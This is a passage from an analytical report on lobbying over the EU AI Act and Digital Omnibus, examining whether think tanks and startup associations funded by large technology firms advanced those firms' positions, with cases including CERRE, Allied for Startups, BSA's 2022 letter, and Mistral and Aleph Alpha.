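That reply does not refute SOMO's main argument, however. SOMO accepts that each organisation may sincerely believe its own analysis, but argues that companies fund these groups because "by and large, their analysis will support Big Tech positions", and that the effect comes from many such groups accumulating over time. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared Big Tech's methods with those of the tobacco industry, made a similar point to EUobserver about academics. He said money need not change anyone's mind, but scholars critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for posts that those companies fund. The favoured view then becomes more prominent.

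If companies fund people who already agree with them, the money would matter even if ITIF is telling the truth about every one of its papers. It would have paid for more staff and more reports, and helped those people reach a larger audience.

But SOMO's argument also has a gap, because SOMO infers the effect of funding mostly from the companies' motives. It argues that corporations are not charities, so they must expect something in return. They may well expect a return and not get one, as Microsoft's membership of CEPS suggests. To show that funding influences the debate in the companies' favor, someone would have to compare funded and unfunded groups of similar size, or follow a group's positions before and after a large grant.

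### CERRE's mixed recommendations

CERRE is harder to criticise. The watchdogs themselves have called its study of the Digital Markets Act "rather balanced", and its work on the AI Act fits that description fairly well.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche wrote *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) with support or input from Amazon, Microsoft, the Indian IT company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator. They mainly criticise the Act for assuming a simple chain from model maker to system provider to deployer. Real products often combine several models and services, and they want rules that don't favour one way of organising the work.

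They think it can be useful to give one firm, such as the provider of the finished system, the main responsibility before a product goes on sale. That is close to what Google and Microsoft wanted in 2022. They also ask the Commission's AI Office to clarify the duties of firms that supply components for high-risk systems, so that suppliers are not deterred. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell models and computing power to other businesses, would probably welcome this.

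Their view of what should happen after a sale is less favourable to model makers. They argue that every firm in the chain should have a duty to share the information others need to deal with harm quickly. They point out that makers of less powerful general-purpose models have no duty to monitor problems once their models are in use, and that this could leave gaps when something goes wrong. They also say the Act "barely contemplates" the cloud platforms that host large numbers of models, although these could be pivotal for spotting risks. Amazon and Microsoft both run such platforms.

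The Act decides which models face the strictest duties by how much computing power was used to train them. Meyers and colleagues also want the AI Office to reconsider this test, because newer techniques can produce capable models with much less computing. It is less clear whom this proposal would help. A different test could free some of the largest companies' models from the extra duties, or extend those duties to smaller models that now escape them.

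The paper appeared in November 2025, the same month the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. It notes the growing view that the Act risks stifling innovation, but says the Act "reflects many principles of better regulation". None of its five main recommendations asks for the Commission's proposed delay to the high-risk rules. It describes the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the AI Office had finalised earlier that year, as a voluntary tool to help model makers comply. It generally favours broad principles that companies work out with regulators, because this leaves room for different business practices and can lower costs. Large technology companies tend to like that approach too, although Engler and Renda had suggested a voluntary code three years earlier in a paper with a very different funder.

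CERRE returned to the high-risk rules in June 2026, a month after Parliament and the Council reached their deal on the Omnibus, as CCStartup reported. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) covers what firms should tell each other, and Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) covers when changing a system makes a firm its legal provider. In *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, which summarises both papers, Schnurr says that responsibility should follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". Both Google and its critics could accept that principle, but the critics would say that Google is often the best-placed actor.

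Apple, Microsoft and the travel site Booking.com were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to this series. CERRE says that its research follows "the strictest academic independence" and that these members bear no responsibility for the contents. It also says that corporate members discuss each draft with national regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups under the Chatham House rule, which forbids revealing later who said what. A company can benefit from such a meeting even if the final paper goes against it, because it hears regulators' concerns and can put its case to them while the AI Office is still writing its guidelines.

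## Did startup groups speak for startups or for large technology firms?

On 27 September 2022, ten industry associations, including Allied for Startups, urged the EU institutions in a joint letter to keep general-purpose AI out of the AI Act. BSA, The Software Alliance, a trade association for business software companies, organised the letter. Microsoft created BSA in 1988, and critics have accused it of recruiting small firms to back Microsoft's causes, according to Schyns.

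According to BSA's (2022) summary, the signatories argued that rules for general-purpose AI would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI. They also expected the rules to harm open-source development and slow the adoption of AI in Europe. Morrison (2022) reported in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* that BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi wanted duties divided more clearly between developers and deployers, with each duty going to the firm best placed to handle it. Google and Microsoft made much the same case that year.

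Large technology companies also asked members of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance to sign the letter. The alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, advised its members not to. Its secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti, told Schyns that the alliance saw no benefit in the letter for small firms or startups.

### What the letter meant for a small firm

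Suppose a firm with ten employees builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool uses a large company's language model, which the firm can reach only over the internet. The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so the small firm is the provider of a high-risk system. How much of the compliance work it must do alone depends on whether the Act also places high-risk duties on the model's maker.

| Task | If the model maker is exempt | If the model maker is covered |
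|---|---|---|
| Document the data used to train the model | The small firm, which has never seen the data | The model maker |
| Test the model itself for bias | The small firm, by sending it queries | The model maker |
| Document any data the small firm added | The small firm | The small firm |
| Test the finished tool on job applications | The small firm | The small firm |

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance argued in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that exempting the makers of general-purpose models could make compliance impossible for small firms that build on them. These firms couldn't check the source data, complete the technical documentation or guarantee that the model maker had managed risks properly, so they would have to rely on its good faith. The alliance wanted makers of cutting-edge models to meet the Act's requirements "as much as possible" before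 selling access. One company would then do work that hundreds of its customers would otherwise repeat.

BSA told Schyns that it was also concerned for small firms. It predicted that developers "large and small" would face requirements that were sometimes technically impossible to meet, and that users would lose access to AI tools. The bottom row of the table gives this argument some support. A model maker can test whether its model treats men's and women's names differently, but it can't test a hiring tool that another firm has yet to build.

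A startup association could sincerely support BSA's letter, particularly if some of its members made general-purpose models themselves. But the exemption would free Microsoft and Google from the duties immediately, while small firms that build on other companies' models would benefit only indirectly. They would gain only if the exemption kept models cheaper or more widely available, and by enough to outweigh the extra compliance work.

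### What Allied for Startups asked for

Allied for Startups' first requests had little to do with its sponsors. The day after the Commission proposed the Act, the group welcomed the proposal in *Designing Artificial Intelligence requirements that consider startups* (2021) but warned of a "heavy regulatory load". It supported regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products under a regulator's supervision.

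Early in 2022 the group published *What do startups need from the Artificial Intelligence Act?*, a blog post that doesn't mention general-purpose AI. It complained that certification could take six months to a year and asked for a fast track of less than four weeks. It also wanted lawmakers to judge a system by its use rather than its sector, and said complete, error-free training data was almost impossible to achieve. Large companies might have welcomed these changes too, but a four-week limit matters most to a firm that could run out of money while waiting for certification.

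The association entered the dispute over general-purpose AI through the BSA letter. Before Parliament's vote in June 2023, it published an open letter, *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups*, which still dealt mostly with startups' practical needs. It asked for free sandboxes and startup seats on any advisory committee. It also warned against "overregulating the use of foundation models", large models that other firms adapt, because many startups rely on them.

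By October 2023 this was its main subject. In *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups* (2023), it gave three reasons for leaving general-purpose AI and foundation models out of the Act:

- Because general-purpose AI has no specific purpose, rules for it would leave startups unsure which systems counted as risky.
- Many startups would face the duties themselves. That would keep some out of the market and leave others with fewer models to use.
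- The new rules would overlap with existing law, especially on copyright.

Allied for Startups' third argument closely matches what its sponsors wanted. Parliament had proposed that makers of generative models publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that Microsoft called this "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta thought the Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Allied for Startups called it "unworkable in practice" and said it duplicated the Copyright Directive. BSA and other industry associations also argued that existing copyright law was enough, in a joint statement published as DOT Europe's *AI Act*. Startups that trained their own models had the same reason to object, but those that only used Google's model had no training data of their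 own to summarise.

On foundation models, however, Allied for Startups opposed regulation more strongly than two of its sponsors, Microsoft and Google. By autumn 2023, Microsoft welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach", though it wanted exemptions and no mandatory role for independent experts. Google wanted to limit the rules to the most capable models in high-risk uses. Allied for Startups still opposed specific rules for any foundation models. Stronger opposition from a startup group can help a sponsor by making the sponsor's own request look moderate, but it could equally come from members who dislike new regulation in general.

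### The association and the Digital Omnibus

When the Commission prepared to reopen the Act in 2025, Allied for Startups concentrated on the high-risk rules. In *A simplified digital single market for innovation and growth* (2025), it pointed out that the technical standards firms would use to comply weren't ready, although the deadline was less than a year away. It asked for consistent guidance and a pause on new digital laws. In November it welcomed the Commission's proposed delay as "more realistic".

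Its position paper of March 2026, *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals*, asked for fixed dates and a clear legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems. It also asked for the law to recognise startups and fast-growing firms as a separate group, because definitions based on size overlook their particular problems.

The large companies' trade associations also wanted more time. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include big American technology firms, called for a pause. But the request for a separate startup category would not help Google or Microsoft.

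Some of the association's other requests in the Omnibus debate could have hurt its sponsors. It supported making it easier to move data between cloud providers, which reduces customers' dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also warned against letting browsers reject advertising cookies automatically. Blocking that proposal would limit the power of Apple and Google, which make the leading browsers, but it would also protect the advertising business of Google and Meta. The association opposed a general right for customers to leave cloud contracts early, because startups that sell software by subscription depend on long contracts. Large cloud companies would probably oppose that right too.

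The association also works with OpenAI, a leading maker of general-purpose models. In September 2025 the two held a policy event in Brussels where 63 participants drafted proposals on AI. *Hacktivate AI* (2025) states that these proposals did not necessarily represent the organisers' views. The event does not show that OpenAI determined the association's position.

### How Allied for Startups answers the charge

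Schyns wrote that Microsoft was also sponsoring the association by 2023, and that observers had noticed how closely the group's positions followed Big Tech's. Allied for Startups has given four answers to this kind of criticism.

The association told Schyns that its sponsors have no voting rights. This rules out formal control, but a sponsor can still have influence if the staff know that it might stop its funding. Knowing how much each sponsor pays would help show whether the association could afford to lose one.

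Allied for Startups also said that "all our positions are formed in consultation with our startup association members." There is some support for this, as it reported consulting 46 member associations for its feedback to the EU's expert group on AI (Allied for Startups, 2019). A similar record for the BSA letter would be more useful, because members whose startups built on other companies' models had good reason to object to it.

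Its third answer was that "many European startups are in the scope, too" of the proposed duties. The wording is almost identical to a line in Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), in which 45% of startups described their own AI as general-purpose. The point is reasonable, but the survey can't have been the reason the association signed BSA's letter, because Liebl and Klein began collecting answers in mid-October, about three weeks after BSA published the letter.

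The fourth answer concerns money. Allied for Startups told SOMO that sponsors do not influence its positions, and that its reliance on Big Tech reflected a "deep interdependence" between American funding, from venture capital as well as Big Tech, and the growth of technology companies worldwide. Startups do often need American investors, but this only explains why the association depends on Big Tech, and that dependence creates the conflict of interest. The association also has non-American backers, such as the German delivery company Delivery Hero, which became a partner in June 2025, according to Allied for Startups' *The latest news*.

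SOMO also invited the technology companies to respond, but none did, according to *SOMO alleges that Big Tech is distorting democracy and dismantling safeguards* (Silva and Norigami, 2026). The sponsors' own account of what they expect for their money is therefore missing.

### SME Connect and an earlier case

SME Connect's defence is different: it presents itself as a meeting place. Its "Friends of SMEs" network includes Amazon, Google and Meta. When Schyns asked about its role in the AI Act debate, the reply came from Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the Act for Parliament's centre-right group. Voss said that SME Connect brings small firms together with other companies, including Big Tech, and that the register shows this. He said it "merely facilitates discussions", takes no position and sends MEPs no written input.

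That may be true of its work on the AI Act, but it is harder to reconcile with its role in the Digital Services Act debate. During that debate, SME Connect set up a Coalition for Digital Ads of SMEs, which SOMO lists among the groups that opposed limits on personalised advertising. Even a neutral host decides whom to invite, and an MEP at an SME Connect event could hear small firms' concerns with Google also present.

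A clearer precedent comes from the debate on the Digital Markets Act. The Google-funded Connected Commerce Council sent MEPs voting recommendations in the name of small firms, but when journalists contacted those firms, most did not remember signing.

### Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha

In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) alleged that Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two startups that lobbied for themselves, had "captured" the negotiations together with Big Tech and weakened the rules for general-purpose AI.

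Mistral and Aleph Alpha both had unusually good access to policymakers. Mistral had only 22 employees, but a little over two months after its founding it met Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission department responsible for the Act. It was also invited to dinner with President Macron. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who had called for more regulation while in office. By 2023 he was arguing that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, 12 times between June and November 2023. It told officials that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

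France, Germany and Italy then pressed for lighter rules. The December 2023 deal dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed for general-purpose AI, including checks on fundamental rights. Transparency duties remained, and Corporate Europe Observatory noted that only OpenAI's GPT-4 then exceeded the computing threshold for the stricter ones. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

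The Act's final rules for general-purpose AI models were weaker than Parliament's version but stronger than the Commission's original proposal, which had no specific duties for these models. SOMO overstates the startups' success when it suggests that self-regulation through codes of conduct prevailed, because the Act's duties are binding and only the code of practice is voluntary.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of €15 million. Mistral, which had presented itself as a European alternative to the American companies, would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies were already preparing the deal during the negotiations. He reported that people involved had noticed Big Tech's lobbying fade towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work".

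Green MEPs asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, in breach of lobbying transparency rules. The Commission announced it would look at the partnership under competition law. A competition review could establish whether the partnership harmed competitors, but not whether Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Corporate Europe Observatory's article includes no reply from Mistral to the accusation.

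The accusation of speaking for large technology firms is weaker against Mistral and Aleph Alpha than against Allied for Startups, because both companies made general-purpose models. Parliament's rules would have applied to them directly, so they had reason to oppose the rules even without Microsoft's involvement. Officials also knew what both firms sold. Microsoft's investment in Mistral was only a seventh as large as the €105 million the company had raised in 2023, and it can't explain why Aleph Alpha took the same position. Showing that Mistral was a front would require evidence that Microsoft had asked it to lobby or had made the deal conditional on lobbying.

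The two companies could speak credibly for startups that make models, but less credibly for the firm with the hiring tool, which needs information about the underlying model whether Microsoft or Mistral made it.

### What startups told researchers

Liebl and Klein's survey is the most detailed evidence of startups' views during the negotiations. They questioned 113 AI startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and 15 venture capital firms. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, published the results with help from national AI associations and startup centres. One contributor, AI Sweden, has government support. The survey does not list Allied for Startups as a contributor or name any corporate sponsor, but appliedAI and the associations may have technology companies as members or partners.

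Between a third and a half of the startups thought their main product would count as high-risk, far above the 5% to 15% that the Commission expected. About half thought the Act would slow their AI work. They also expected American Big Tech companies and startups outside the EU to gain most from it.

These answers need some caution because only 65% of the startups had looked into the Act before the survey, and they classified their own products. The Council's 2022 text also defined general-purpose AI very broadly, including systems for image recognition and translation. A startup with a translation tool could therefore fall into the category without making anything comparable to GPT-4.

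The survey's summary also wrongly gives 16% as the share of startups considering leaving the EU or giving up AI. In the detailed results, that share is around 12%, and 16% is the share that expected the Act to help them. Allied for Startups' *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey* repeats the 16% figure for leaving or stopping and omits the startups that expected to benefit.

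Klein called regulating general-purpose AI "a reasonable idea", since most large models came from outside the EU, but he thought the proposed approach could have severe effects. He and Liebl recommended that lawmakers consider startups that would themselves count as providers, not that they leave general-purpose AI alone. They reported no results on whether startups wanted the duties to fall on model makers or on the firms using their models, the question on which Allied for Startups and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance disagreed.

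The associations' own statements support both answers. In March 2023, a group of startup and AI associations, with France Digitale as the contact, published *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act*. They opposed adding provisions for every application that attracted public attention, citing ChatGPT as an example. But 60 companies and business associations signed the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, which included a call for duties to be balanced between model makers and their customers. The alliance's network has 45,000 firms, so 60 signatories can't show what most of them wanted.

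The groups disagreed much less about delaying the high-risk rules. Toffaletti, in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, supported a delay in autumn 2025 because the tools firms needed to comply were missing. The European AI Forum, which brings together national AI associations, welcomed the longer deadlines in *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025). France Digitale judged the proposal generally beneficial to startups in March 2026. Allied for Startups, which also supported the delay, therefore agreed with both Big Tech and the alliance that had rejected BSA's letter.

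A delay may not solve companies' biggest problem. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which drew on interviews with companies, found that they struggled less with the AI Act itself than with its overlap with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small firms often could not tell which rules applied to them.
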